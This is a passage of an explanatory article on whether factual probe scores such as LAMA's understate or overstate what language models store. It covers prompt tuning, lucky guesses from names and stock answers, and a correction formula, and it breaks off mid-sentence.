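# Do factual probe scores understate or overstate what a language model knows?

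## How a factual probe works

A factual probe tests how much a language model has learned about the world from its training text. The tester gives the model an incomplete statement, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks whether the completion the model rates most probable is correct. The score is the percentage of correct completions over thousands of statements, and since 2019 researchers have treated it as a measure of a model's factual knowledge.

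Researchers disagree on how to interpret the percentage of sentences a model completes correctly. It can be too low because a model may complete a sentence wrongly even though it has learned the fact, or too high because a model may produce the right word without having learned the fact. When testers tune their prompts to get more right answers, the tuning may itself supply some of those answers.

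### How a model fills a gap

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns probabilities to the words that could fill a given position in it. Strictly, the units are tokens, and a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Most current models predict what comes next using only the text to the left of the position. Early probing work centred on BERT, a Google model that uses the text on both sides of a gap.

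*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to predict hidden words. The training program picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and replaced four out of five of these with a special blank symbol. For each picked token, the network used the rest of the passage to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary of 30,000, and the softmax function turned these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then adjusted the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. Because the network learned to fill in the blank symbol, a tester can put the same symbol into a new sentence and read off the probabilities.

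The training text contained about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. Nobody marked any of it as factual, but a network that has to fill gaps in sentences about Dante will do better if its weights somehow connect Dante with Florence, so we can expect the weights to hold some facts. This first round of training on raw text is called pretraining, and a pretrained model has had no other training.

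### Facts, relations and prompts

In this literature, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. The same relation can apply to many subjects, since everybody has a place of birth. Wikidata, a collaboratively edited database, holds a vast number of facts in this form, so researchers can use it to write test questions with known answers.

A prompt is the text that the tester gives the model. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the usual way to make one. The tester writes a template for each relation, such as "X was born in ___", and replaces X with each subject in turn. Researchers call the result a cloze sentence, an older term for a fill-in-the-blank exercise. A prompt can also be an ordinary question, such as "Where was Dante born?"

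Hugging Face's *LAMA* page, a public catalogue entry for the best-known set of such prompts, shows a complete record. The subject is "president of the French Republic", the relation is "applies to jurisdiction" (P1001 in Wikidata), the object is France, and the template is "X is a legal term in Y". Filling in the subject gives the prompt "president of the French Republic is a legal term in ___". This is clumsy English, and a model may get it wrong because of the wording.

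### The LAMA benchmark

LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis, is the benchmark that started this line of work. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built it for *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to test whether a pretrained model could replace a database of facts without further training or a hand-built system for extracting facts from text. They drew the facts from four sources, including a set of commonsense statements and 305 reworded quiz-style questions. Later work has mostly used the largest source, a collection of Wikidata facts named T-REx, and the scores below all come from that part.

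The T-REx part of the LAMA probe covers 34,039 facts across 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. An automatic procedure matched each fact to a Wikipedia passage, with a measured accuracy of 97.8%. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so it probably contained a sentence stating the answer for most of the test facts.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation. They noticed that other wordings scored higher or lower for some relations, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models know.

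The test includes only facts whose object is a single token, which excludes answers such as "New York". To produce a longer answer, a model needs a search procedure with its own settings, such as how many candidates to keep and how to penalise length, and the choice of settings would have made models harder to compare.

Petroni and colleagues tested six models, one of which had a vocabulary of 800,000 words. Choosing the right word from that many is harder than choosing it from 30,000, so they had every model rank only the words that all six shared. There were about 21,000 of these, counting capitalized and lowercase forms as different words.

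The scoring rule is precision at one: a fact counts 1 if the correct object ranks first in that vocabulary and 0 otherwise. Some relations allow several true answers (France shares a border with more than one country), so the scorer removes the other known true objects from the ranking before checking where the tested one stands. The final figure is an average of averages. If relation $j$ has $n_j$ test facts, and the model gets $c_j$ of them right, then

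$$\text{probe score} = \frac{1}{41}\sum_{j=1}^{41}\frac{c_j}{n_j}.$$

The probe score is the share of tested facts for which the model gives the correct object. Each relation has equal weight, so one with few test facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

### Two queries from prompt to score

Petroni and colleagues list BERT-large's five most probable completions for a random sample of prompts, with the log probability of each. In the two examples shown here, the correct answers are Paris for Adam and Florence for Conti.

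| Rank | Adolphe Adam died in ___ | Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris (−0.5) | Rome (−1.8) |
| 2 | London (−3.5) | Florence (−1.8) |
| 3 | Vienna (−3.6) | Naples (−1.9) |
| 4 | Berlin (−3.8) | Milan (−2.4) |
| 5 | Brussels (−4.0) | Bologna (−2.5) |

In the first example, the tester puts Adam's name into the template for place of death, feeds the sentence to BERT-large with the blank symbol at the end, and ranks the 21,000 words by probability. Paris, the correct answer, ranks first with a log probability of −0.5, or about 61% (assuming natural logarithms), against about 3% for London. Precision at one is therefore 1, and the fact adds one to the count of correct answers for its relation.

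For Conti, the model gives Rome and Florence about 17% each, equal to the first decimal place, but Rome is marginally ahead. The fact therefore scores 0, the same as if the model had ranked Florence last. Every candidate on the list is an Italian city, so the model has narrowed the answer down a good deal, but the score doesn't reflect this. Small mismatches of form also count as failures. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" the model puts "dogs" first where the answer key has "dog", and for the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes it puts "Labour" first where the key has "Labor". Scores are much higher under a looser rule. BERT has the correct object among its top ten words for around 60% of the facts and among its top hundred for about 80%.

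### The score and the share of facts stored

Petroni and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact "if it can successfully predict masked objects in cloze sentences" that express the fact. This operational definition fixes the meaning of "knows" by a test that anyone can run. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, restate the procedure and the inference usually drawn from it, that the model encodes information about the fact if its top word matches the answer. This inference draws a conclusion about the model's weights from its observed output.

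A stored fact is one whose subject-specific content is in the model's weights, whether or not a given prompt brings it out. For example, Conti's birthplace is stored if the weights connect Conti in particular with being born in Florence. A general tendency to link people with Italian names to large Italian cities is not enough, even when it produces the right city. Some cases are unclear. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT-large may have picked up associations between subjects and objects merely because the two often occur together. An association between Conti and Florence that doesn't include whether he was born, worked or died there is only part of the fact.

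Latent knowledge is the part of the stored facts that the model does not state when someone asks in the ordinary way.

Most people want to learn from a probe what share of the facts a model stores, but different shares can produce the same score. A model that gives correct answers for 310 of 1,000 test facts scores 31%. It might store 400 of the facts (40%), with the prompts eliciting 250 of those and lucky guesses adding 60 from the other 600. Or it might store only 200 (20%), with the prompts eliciting 190 and lucky guesses adding 120 from the other 800.

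### The scores of 2019

BERT-base scored 31.1% on the Wikidata facts and BERT-large 32.3%. Petroni and colleagues calculated that a system would score 22.0% if it ignored the subject and always gave the most common object for the relation in the test set.

| Type of relation | Example | Relations | Majority answer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | capital of | 2 | 1.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
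| Many-to-one | place of birth | 23 | 23.9 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | shares border with | 16 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| All | | 41 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

The four other models in the comparison, all older or smaller designs, scored between 4.7% and 18.3%, less than they would have scored by always giving the majority answer. BERT's figures impressed people at the time because they came close to the 33.8% scored by a conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to state them, with generous help in matching names. BERT was not given those sentences. But its large lead over the majority answer is in two relations about capital cities, and on the sixteen many-to-many relations its lead is under three points.

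These figures come from small early models and don't indicate what a current model would score, but the method is still used. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) describes knowledge probes as "the primary diagnostic tool" for what a model learned during pretraining. It uses BEAR, a successor to LAMA that turns each candidate answer into a complete statement and checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the true one. This removes the single-token restriction. BEAR also balances the answers so that no one object dominates a relation. LAMA is still used too, and *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) takes its test facts from eight of LAMA's Wikidata relations.

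### Claims that a model knows more than it says

How these scores are interpreted matters more now than in 2019, because researchers have begun to base strong claims about latent knowledge on them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) scored three open-weight models in two ways, from the probabilities that a model gives to its answers and from its internal activations. The internal score was higher by 40% on average in relative terms. They warn that knowledge a model holds but does not normally express could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) conclude that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store 95–98% of the facts in their test, yet fail to recall 25–33% of them unless they reason before answering. If that is right, developers gain little from adding more facts to the training data and should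 work on recall. At the Bank of England, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found in *Revealing economic facts* that a simple regression on a model's internal states estimates figures such as county unemployment better than the model's written answers do.

All three claims depend on the difference between a higher score and a lower one. If the higher score includes guesses, or information supplied by the tester's examples, part of that difference is not latent knowledge. "The facts a model stores" also may not be a single quantity. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked facts during training and found that a model that had learned a fact for one task often could not use it in another, and that different tasks relied on different sets of weights for the same fact.

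### Elicitation and teaching

Soon after LAMA appeared, researchers raised BERT's score by replacing the hand-written prompts with better ones, without changing the model's weights. Such an increase can happen in two ways.

Elicitation raises the score by bringing out facts that the model already stores. Suppose BERT-large stores Conti's birthplace, Florence, but ranks Rome first when given the standard template. A tester rewrites the prompt as "The birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti is the city of ___", and the model now ranks Florence first. The new wording adds no information about Conti, so the answer must have come from the weights.

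Teaching raises the score by passing information from the examples used to build the probe to the model or to the probe itself. Suppose an obscure actor's native language is French, but the model doesn't store this fact. A tester tunes a prompt on several hundred facts about native languages, and the answer to most of them is French. The tuned prompt pushes the model towards "French" for nearly any name, including the actor's. The score rises because the model now gives the correct answer for the actor, even though it stores no more facts than before.

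Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, draw the same distinction for fine-tuning, where the new information goes into the weights. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already has or teach it a new one, and they point out that accuracy alone does not separate these cases. Both can start from the same score, since a model that has an ability but does not show it scores the same as one that lacks it, and both can improve as the number of examples grows.

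The usual safeguard is to test on held-out facts, which do not occur among the examples used to build the probe. LAMA comes with no training examples, so researchers who tune prompts collect their own. One collection, which Zhong and colleagues reuse, has 1,000 facts per relation, none of which appears in LAMA. Testing on held-out facts prevents a tuned prompt from simply reproducing an answer from its own examples. It would not have prevented the correct answer about the French actor, because he was not among the examples either.

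## The argument that any prompt gives a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound, which led researchers to tune prompts and therefore to need held-out facts. To support this claim, they compared a language model to a conventional database, which stores each relation under a single name, such as "works-For". If a user queries "is-working-for" instead, the database finds nothing and its accuracy is 0, even though it still holds all its facts about who works for whom. Similarly, a model may store facts that a given template does not retrieve, so its score is a lower bound on what it knows.

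The comparison with a database works better for failures than for successes. A database returns nothing when the relation name is wrong, so a bad query can only lower its score. But BERT ranks some word first for every prompt, and that word is sometimes right by luck.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, gave a reason why wording should matter so much. A model may have learned where Barack Obama was born from a sentence such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", and the prompt "Barack Obama was born in ___" may be too unlike that sentence to elicit the answer. They illustrated the effect with DirectX, a Microsoft product. For the hand-written prompt "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT gives Intel about 35% and Microsoft 11%, so it gets the fact wrong. For the paraphrase "DirectX is created by ___", it ranks Microsoft first,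 but only because Intel has dropped to 10%. Microsoft's probability is still 11%, so a probe can count a fact as known under one prompt and unknown under another even when the right answer is equally probable under both.

### What the argument assumes

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the fact.
2. A correct answer shows that the model stores the fact.
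3. The prompt itself carries no information about the answers.

To see why it needs all of them, let $K$ be the share of test facts that the model stores. The recall rate $r$ is the share of stored facts that the probe gets the model to produce. The guess rate $g$ is the share of facts not stored that the probe nevertheless scores as correct. Then

$$\text{probe score} = rK + g(1-K).$$

If wrong answers did show missing facts, $r$ would be 1 and nobody would gain anything by looking for a better prompt. If correct answers always come from stored facts, and the prompt gives nothing away, then $g$ is 0 and the score is $rK$, which cannot be more than $K$. That is the lower bound. But if the model can guess, or the prompt can supply answers, $g$ is above 0. The score then overstates $K$ whenever

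$$g(1-K) > (1-r)K,$$

that is, whenever the lucky guesses outnumber the stored facts that the prompt misses. In the earlier example of a model that scores 31%, the score is nine points too low if the model stores 400 of the 1,000 facts, and eleven points too high if it stores 200.

Petroni and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues argued mainly that wrong answers don't show missing facts. They made it true by definition that a correct answer shows knowledge, since both teams count a model as knowing a fact if its top word matches the answer key. That definition doesn't establish what is in the weights. Jiang and colleagues did check for one kind of guessing, by repeating their tests on a version of LAMA without the facts that a model could guess from the subject's name. Scores fell sharply, but their best prompts still beat the hand-written ones by a wide margin, so name-based guesses probably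 don't explain the whole improvement, though other kinds of guess might contribute.

A template such as "X was born in ___" reveals very little beyond the kind of answer wanted. This premise became harder to defend only when researchers started choosing prompts based on their results.

### How Jiang and colleagues found better prompts

Jiang and colleagues generated candidate prompts in two ways. The first was to mine Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a relation, using pairs taken from Wikidata. The words between the two names often express the relation, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields the template "x was born in y". When the relation is expressed elsewhere in the sentence, as in "The capital of France is Paris", a grammatical parser finds the phrase that links the names and produces "capital of x is y". Mining produces varied prompts, but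 many don't express the relation, because a sentence can mention both names for other reasons.

The other method was to paraphrase an existing prompt by machine translation. The program translated the prompt into seven German versions and each of those back into seven English ones, then ranked the 49 results by the probability the translation system assigned to the round trip. "x shares a border with y" might become "x has a common border with y" or "x adjoins y". Both methods kept 40 candidates per relation.

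To choose among the candidate prompts, they gathered about 950 more facts per relation from Wikidata, excluding any in the LAMA test set, and measured how many the model got right with each prompt. The simplest method was to keep only the most accurate prompt. They also tried averaging the log probabilities from the top few prompts, because the model's training text may have expressed different facts in different wordings. Averaging logs also helps by moving an object far down the combined ranking if any one prompt makes it very improbable.

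The most successful method gave the prompts unequal weights. For a subject $x$, a relation $r$ and a candidate object $y$, the score is

$$s(y\mid x,r)=\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{r,i}\,\log P(y\mid x,t_{r,i}),$$

where $t_{r,i}$ is the $i$-th prompt for the relation, $T$ is the number of prompts, and the weights $w_{r,i}$ are positive and add up to 1. (The $r$ here labels the relation and is not the recall rate.) A training program set the weights to make the correct objects of the example facts as probable as possible. BERT's own weights did not change at any point.

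### What the better prompts gained

The table shows the best result for each approach. The "per fact" rows use the ordinary probe score. For the "per answer" rows, Jiang and colleagues computed accuracy separately for each distinct correct answer and then averaged the results, so French counts once among native languages no matter how many people in the test set speak it.

| Model and scoring | Majority answer | Hand-written prompt | Best single prompt | Weighted prompts |
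|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, per fact | 22.0 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.6 |
| BERT-base, per answer | 2.2 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| BERT-large, per fact | 22.0 | 32.3 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| BERT-large, per answer | 2.2 | 25.7 | 28.1 | 30.7 |

Jiang and colleagues interpret the rise from 31.1% to 39.6% as a tighter lower bound on what BERT-base knows. The per-answer scores make this less certain. On those scores, the best single prompt gains nothing on BERT-base, and the weighted prompts gain 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 on the ordinary score. We would see this pattern if the new prompts biased BERT towards common answers, although BERT may also store more facts that have common answers.

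Some of the improvement almost certainly comes from better elicitation. The largest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y". Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, traced this gain to a grammatical mismatch. The answer key lists religions as nouns, such as "Islam", but the hand-written template calls for an adjective, such as "Islamic". A model that had stored the right religion would therefore have failed if it completed the template grammatically.

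Other gains came from changing a single word:

| Relation | Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Position played | "plays *in* y position" to "plays *at* y position" | 23.2 |
| Country of origin | "was *created* in y" to "was *made* in y" | 10.8 |
| Country of origin | "*was* created in y" to "*is* created in y" | 10.0 |

With the original wording, BERT-large ranks "midfielder" third for Patrick Oboya, a midfielder, behind "centre" and "center". The higher score with "at" has two possible explanations. The model may have stored players' positions all along, since "at" contains no information about who plays where. Or "at" may make "midfielder" more probable for every player, which would also raise the score if midfielders are common in the test set, because there are only a few positions to choose from. Jiang and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. *Knowledgeable or Educated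 Guess? (2021)* supports the second, arguing that better prompts fit the spread of answers better without retrieving more.

Many of the mined prompts are also poor questions. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, sampled 200 templates from the collection that Jiang and colleagues released, and judged that only about 40% expressed the intended relation for even some subjects. One template for a person's place of work is "x to meet y". The sample came from the whole collection, not just the winning prompts, but odd prompts received weight too. In the weighted set for religion, 19% of the weight went to "y tirthankara x", which points to one particular religion because a tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism.

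Jiang and colleagues found that prompt weights trained on one model worked well on another. BERT-base scored slightly higher with the weights learned on BERT-large (40.1%) than with its own. This shows that the prompts don't exploit quirks of a single network, but not that they bring out stored facts, because a prompt that favours common answers should transfer just as well.

They also tried to improve the prompts by replacing each word in turn with the one BERT assigned the highest probability, given the example facts. The weighted score on the test facts fell slightly, from 38.1% to 37.5%, and they suspected that some of the new prompts fit the examples too closely.

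### Wording and wrong answers in later models

The claim that a model can answer wrongly and still know the fact has held up well. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models (2024)* classes such facts as "prompt-sensitive known knowledge" and reviews ways to write prompts that elicit them.

The largest test of wording is MyriadLAMA, which Zhao and colleagues built from LAMA's 41 relations. They wrote five templates for each relation, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and checked the results by hand. Combined with alternative names for the subjects, the 4,100 templates give 6.49 million prompts. BERT-base scores 0.0% with the worst template for each relation and 35.3% with the best.

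They also tested newer models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, which has about 70 times as many weights as BERT-base. Some prompts began with four solved examples, which never included the fact being tested.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama3-8B, average over templates |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Four, from any relation | 52.1 |
| Four, from the same relation | 68.7 |
| Four, from the same relation with the same template | 72.7 |

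The step from 34.3% to 52.1% is the clearest evidence of elicitation here. Examples drawn from all 41 relations rarely contain anything about the relation under test, so they mostly show the model what kind of reply the tester wants. Without them, only 16% of Llama3-8B's replies were a single word, as the instructions required. The scorer accepted longer replies that contained the answer, so length alone did not cause the low score. The later steps are harder to interpret because examples from the same relation make the question clearer but also show the model some typical answers.

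Adolphs and colleagues had already raised BERT-large's LAMA score from 32.5% to 44.8% by putting ten examples in the prompt, and concluded that models contain more knowledge than researchers had assumed. In one of their illustrations, BERT-large completes "Rodmarton is a ___" with "farmer". If the prompt first mentions that a certain airport is an airport, the model switches to "town" (17%) and "village" (15%). If the prompt instead begins "Nantmor is a village", "village" rises to 76%. Rodmarton is a village, but this prompt contains the answer. The ten examples behind the 44.8% were, like Nantmor, chosen because their subjects were similar to the one in question, and similar subjects will often share an answer.

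Larger models can be just as sensitive to the choice of prompt as smaller ones. Without examples, Llama2's accuracy differed between favourable and unfavourable selections of prompts by about 20 points at 7 billion weights, and by about 21 points at 13 billion and 70 billion. Adding four examples to the same template reduced the difference to less than three points at every size.

Zhao and colleagues did not always apply this lesson to their own results. Llama2-7B scored 66.2% with four such examples, and a version further trained to follow instructions scored 59.0%. They suggested that the extra training had erased some facts, but it may only have made them harder to bring out.

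The wording of the answers matters as well. In multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is usually taken to be the option whose text it gives the highest probability. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a billion weights each, one on English text and one on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back. The two training texts had the same content in different words, but the first model scored 44.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and the second scored 40.1%. The team then introduced ParaEval, which scores each option by the most probable of up to six wordings. With this method, the second model was slightly ahead, by 42.7% to 41.5%.

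On a set of school science questions, the first model preferred "Weigh the mineral" to the correct "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", but chose correctly when the right option could be worded as "Streak test". Changes from right to wrong were more common. In English, paraphrasing all the options turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. In one case, the model correctly preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up", but narrowly preferred "Their speed increases" to "Their speed decreases" after the paraphrase. It probably got the original question right more because of the wording than because it knew the subject.

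These experiments therefore support the claim about wrong answers but weaken the claim about correct ones. Janeiro and colleagues nevertheless write that "If at least one reasonable wording receives high probability, the knowledge is present." Their results on MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question, show how far this can mislead. The small English model's score rose from 33.3% to 62.5% when they paraphrased only the correct option, but only to 34.0% when they paraphrased all four. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from giving the correct answer several chances and each of the others only one, and they warn that paraphrasing only the correct option is too optimistic.

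*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models (2024)* describes a similarly one-sided search. A program rewrites a question to make the correct answer as probable as possible, and the fact counts as known if the search succeeds. The only safeguard against the program adding hints to the question is a penalty for changing the question's meaning.

### The bound, and the case for held-out facts

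If every correct answer comes from a stored fact and no prompt hints at the answer, then every score is a lower bound, and the highest is the tightest. The highest scores given above on LAMA's Wikidata facts are 40.1% for BERT-base and 44.8% for BERT-large, so the two models would store at least those shares of the facts, averaged over relations. Trying more prompts never gives an upper bound, because another wording might always bring out more facts. Two lower bounds therefore can't show which of two models stores more.

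A tuned prompt gives a lower bound on what a model knows only if the tuning examples can't give away answers to the test. Jiang and colleagues relied on held-out facts to prevent this, as did *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which used a training signal from the model to pick the words of a prompt. Shin and colleagues also argued that a classifier trained on a model's activations has many parameters of its own, so it can learn the task itself and produce false positives. Because a prompt adds only a few words, they held that prompting gives a lower bound.

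The argument about size is partly convincing. Choosing one prompt out of 40 can convey at most $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3, bits of information per relation, which is far too few to record the birthplaces of a thousand people. But it could be enough to select a prompt that favours the most common answer.

Zhong and colleagues describe a further assumption that made held-out facts seem safe, which is that a fact about one person doesn't help to predict the same kind of fact about another. Different facts about the same person can help to predict each other, since someone born in Honolulu is probably American. But a prompt is tuned only on facts of the same relation about other people, and knowing that Dante was born in Florence should not help to predict where John Donne was born. They say this assumption was part of the reason nobody had yet checked whether tuned prompts were learning from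 their examples.

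## Correct answers that do not show a stored fact

Testing on held-out facts does not rule out guessing, because a model can guess correctly without any tuning. Even a hand-written prompt can get a correct answer from a model that has not stored the fact. If this happens often enough, the lower-bound argument fails.

### Correcting a score for guesses

Recall that a probe score $A$ equals $rK+g(1-K)$, where $K$ is the share of facts stored, $r$ the recall rate and $g$ the guess rate. This two-error model allows for both missed facts and lucky guesses. Suppose a model stores 30% of the test facts, and a tester tries two prompts on it:

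| | Recall rate $r$ | Guess rate $g$ | From recall | From guesses | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.7 | 0.10 | 21% | 7% | 28% | 20% |
| Second prompt | 0.8 | 0.30 | 24% | 21% | 45% | 21% |

The first score is two points too low and the second is fifteen points too high. Recall accounts for just three of the second score's 17 extra points, but a tester who saw only the scores might conclude that the second prompt had brought out many hidden facts.

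The last column removes the guesses. Subtracting $g$ from both sides of the formula for $A$ gives $A-g=K(r-g)$, and therefore

$$\frac{A-g}{1-g}=K\cdot\frac{r-g}{1-g}\le K,$$

because $r$ cannot be more than 1. The corrected score is a genuine lower bound on $K$, and it doesn't require every correct answer to come from a stored fact. It is only informative if $r$ is greater than $g$, since otherwise it comes out at zero or below.

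The tester needs to know $g$, the success rate on facts that the model does not store, but nobody can list those facts. The corrected score falls as $g$ rises, so setting $g$ too high is safe, but setting it too low overstates what the model knows. With $g=0.10$ for the second prompt, the corrected score would be 39% instead of the true 30%. Because $g$ also differs between relations, a tester should correct each relation separately before averaging.

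As a rough estimate, we could set the guess rate $g$ to 22.0%, the score a system gets on LAMA by always giving the majority answer. BERT-large's score would then fall from 32.3% to about 13%. But BERT wasn't trained on the test set and has no information about which answers are common in it, so its guess rate might be lower than 22%. It might also be higher, because BERT can use the subject's name to guess.

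### Names that give the answer away

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagine a quiz contestant who correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French. The contestant could have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant says Italian. BERT-base gave the same two answers. For three other French-speaking actors, it answered Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane).

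To find out how much names contribute to the score, Poerner and colleagues deleted the LAMA facts with helpful names. Their first filter removes a fact if the answer appears inside the subject, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. For a person such as Jean Marais, the second filter has BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___" and the same sentence for "Marais", then removes the fact if the right answer is among the top three for either name. This removed 58% of the facts about native languages and 56% of those about nationality. The remaining set, called LAMA-UHN for "unhelpful names", keeps about four fifths of the Wikidata facts. It is the harder version of LAMA on which Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests.

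| Test set | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without answers inside the subject | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| LAMA-UHN | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

These averages include three relations from outside the Wikidata part, which is why they start below the usual 31.1% and 32.3%.

For the last column, Poerner and colleagues replaced each subject's name with a list of numbers that a separate program had learned from Wikipedia's text and links, so BERT-base could not see how the name was spelled. This version lost only about one point when the facts were deleted, so the deleted facts were not easier in general. Most of BERT-base's nine-point loss probably comes from losing the clues in the names.

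But BERT-base may store some of the answers it lost. For example, it may store Marais's native language and also be able to guess it, and the filter removes the fact whether or not it is stored. LAMA-UHN has a lower guess rate than LAMA, but it is also a different set of facts, with its own value of $K$.

### Stock answers

A model can also guess from the prompt alone. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* tests for this with a second test set, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA but an even spread of answers. The paper samples up to 50,000 facts per relation from Wikidata and groups them by answer. It then drops the answers with fewer facts than the median and reduces the number of facts for each remaining answer to the median. Every birthplace therefore occurs equally often in WIKI-UNI, whereas a few large cities account for many of the birthplaces in LAMA.

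BERT-large hardly changed its behaviour:

| Test set | Facts covered by the five commonest correct answers | Facts for which BERT-large gave one of its five commonest answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 48.0% | 57.9% | 30.4% |
| WIKI-UNI | 7.8% | 52.2% | 16.5% |

On WIKI-UNI, any five answers can be right for at most 7.8% of the facts on average, yet BERT-large gave one of its five most frequent answers 52.2% of the time. At least 44% of its answers were therefore wrong and came from those five. On LAMA, repeating the same answers causes far fewer errors, because BERT's most frequent answers are often the common correct answers in the test set too.

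The fall from 30.4% to 16.5% is weaker evidence. An automatic procedure had matched LAMA's facts to Wikipedia passages, but the WIKI-UNI facts came straight from Wikidata, so many of their subjects may be more obscure. If so, BERT stores fewer of these facts, and part of the fall has nothing to do with guessing.

The same problem affects Kalo and Fichtel's comparison in *KAMEL* (2022). OPT-13b, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, scored 52.9% on LAMA but 24.0% on almost the same relations in their new test set. They point out that LAMA's single-token answers tend to be countries and well-known cities, which are easy to guess. Their set allows long answers and leaves out most answers that appear in the subject's name. It also includes many little-known subjects, such as small municipalities, so a model would score lower on it even if it never guessed.

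Hiding the subject is a more direct way to study guesses. The prompt "___ was born in ___" names no person, so BERT's probabilities for the second gap show what the wording alone suggests. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with BERT's answers on WIKI-UNI when the prompt included the subject. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* calls this "guided guessing", in which the prompt suggests a range of answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

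*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured the score a model can get from the prompt's wording alone. For "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion", BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90%. Always giving the model's top answer for the hand-written prompt without a subject scores 5.2% on LAMA and 1.1% on WIKI-UNI. Always giving the majority answer scores far more, 22.0%, because the model's top answer for the prompt is often not the most common answer in the test set. Training a prompt on example facts can bring the two closer together. So for hand-written prompts, 22% overestimates the score from guessing by the wording alone, and most of BERT's good guesses probably also use the name.

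### How the same bias hides stored facts

The answer a model tends to give to a prompt, whatever the subject, can also displace a correct one. Asked about the religion of Albanians, BERT-base answers "Christian". Xu and colleagues subtracted the network's internal state for the same prompt without a subject from its state at the gap, and the answer changed to "Muslim", which the answer key counts as correct. The same method changed the answer for the ice hockey goaltender Vladislav Tretiak from "midfielder" to "goaltender".

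They applied this subtraction to whole test sets. These scores are higher than usual because the model could choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace.

| Model and prompts | LAMA, before | LAMA, after | WIKI-UNI, before | WIKI-UNI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hand-written | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| BERT-base, from Jiang and colleagues | 38.1 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
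| Llama 2 7B, hand-written | 51.9 | 48.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |

The two-error model explains why the scores move in opposite directions. A bias towards common answers increases $g$ on LAMA, where common answers are often right, and reduces $r$ on both test sets by overriding stored facts. Removing the bias therefore raises the score on WIKI-UNI, where it produced few correct guesses, and lowers the score on LAMA, where the lost correct guesses outnumber the recovered facts.

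We can't treat the 4.7 points that BERT-base lost on LAMA as a measure of guessing, because the subtraction penalises every answer that the prompt favours, including those the model stores. Xu and colleagues found that, for tuned prompts, up to about 90% of the new errors involved favoured answers, and took this as a sign that the subtraction had removed undeserved credit. But we would see the same pattern if it had suppressed stored facts with common answers.

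### Better prompts and the answer key

If prompts influence guesses this much, a search for the highest-scoring prompt may just find one that suggests the right mix of answers. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* tested this idea with three sets of prompts. For each set, the team hid the subject and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between BERT-large's probabilities and the actual mix of answers in LAMA. KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become less alike.

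| Prompts | Score on LAMA | KL divergence from LAMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.4 | 12.27 |
| Mined from Wikipedia by Jiang and colleagues | 39.5 | 10.40 |
| Found by AUTOPROMPT | 40.4 | 10.27 |

The better a set of prompts scored, the closer it came to the mix of answers in the test set. Three averages can't establish a general rule, but some individual prompts are hard to explain in any other way:

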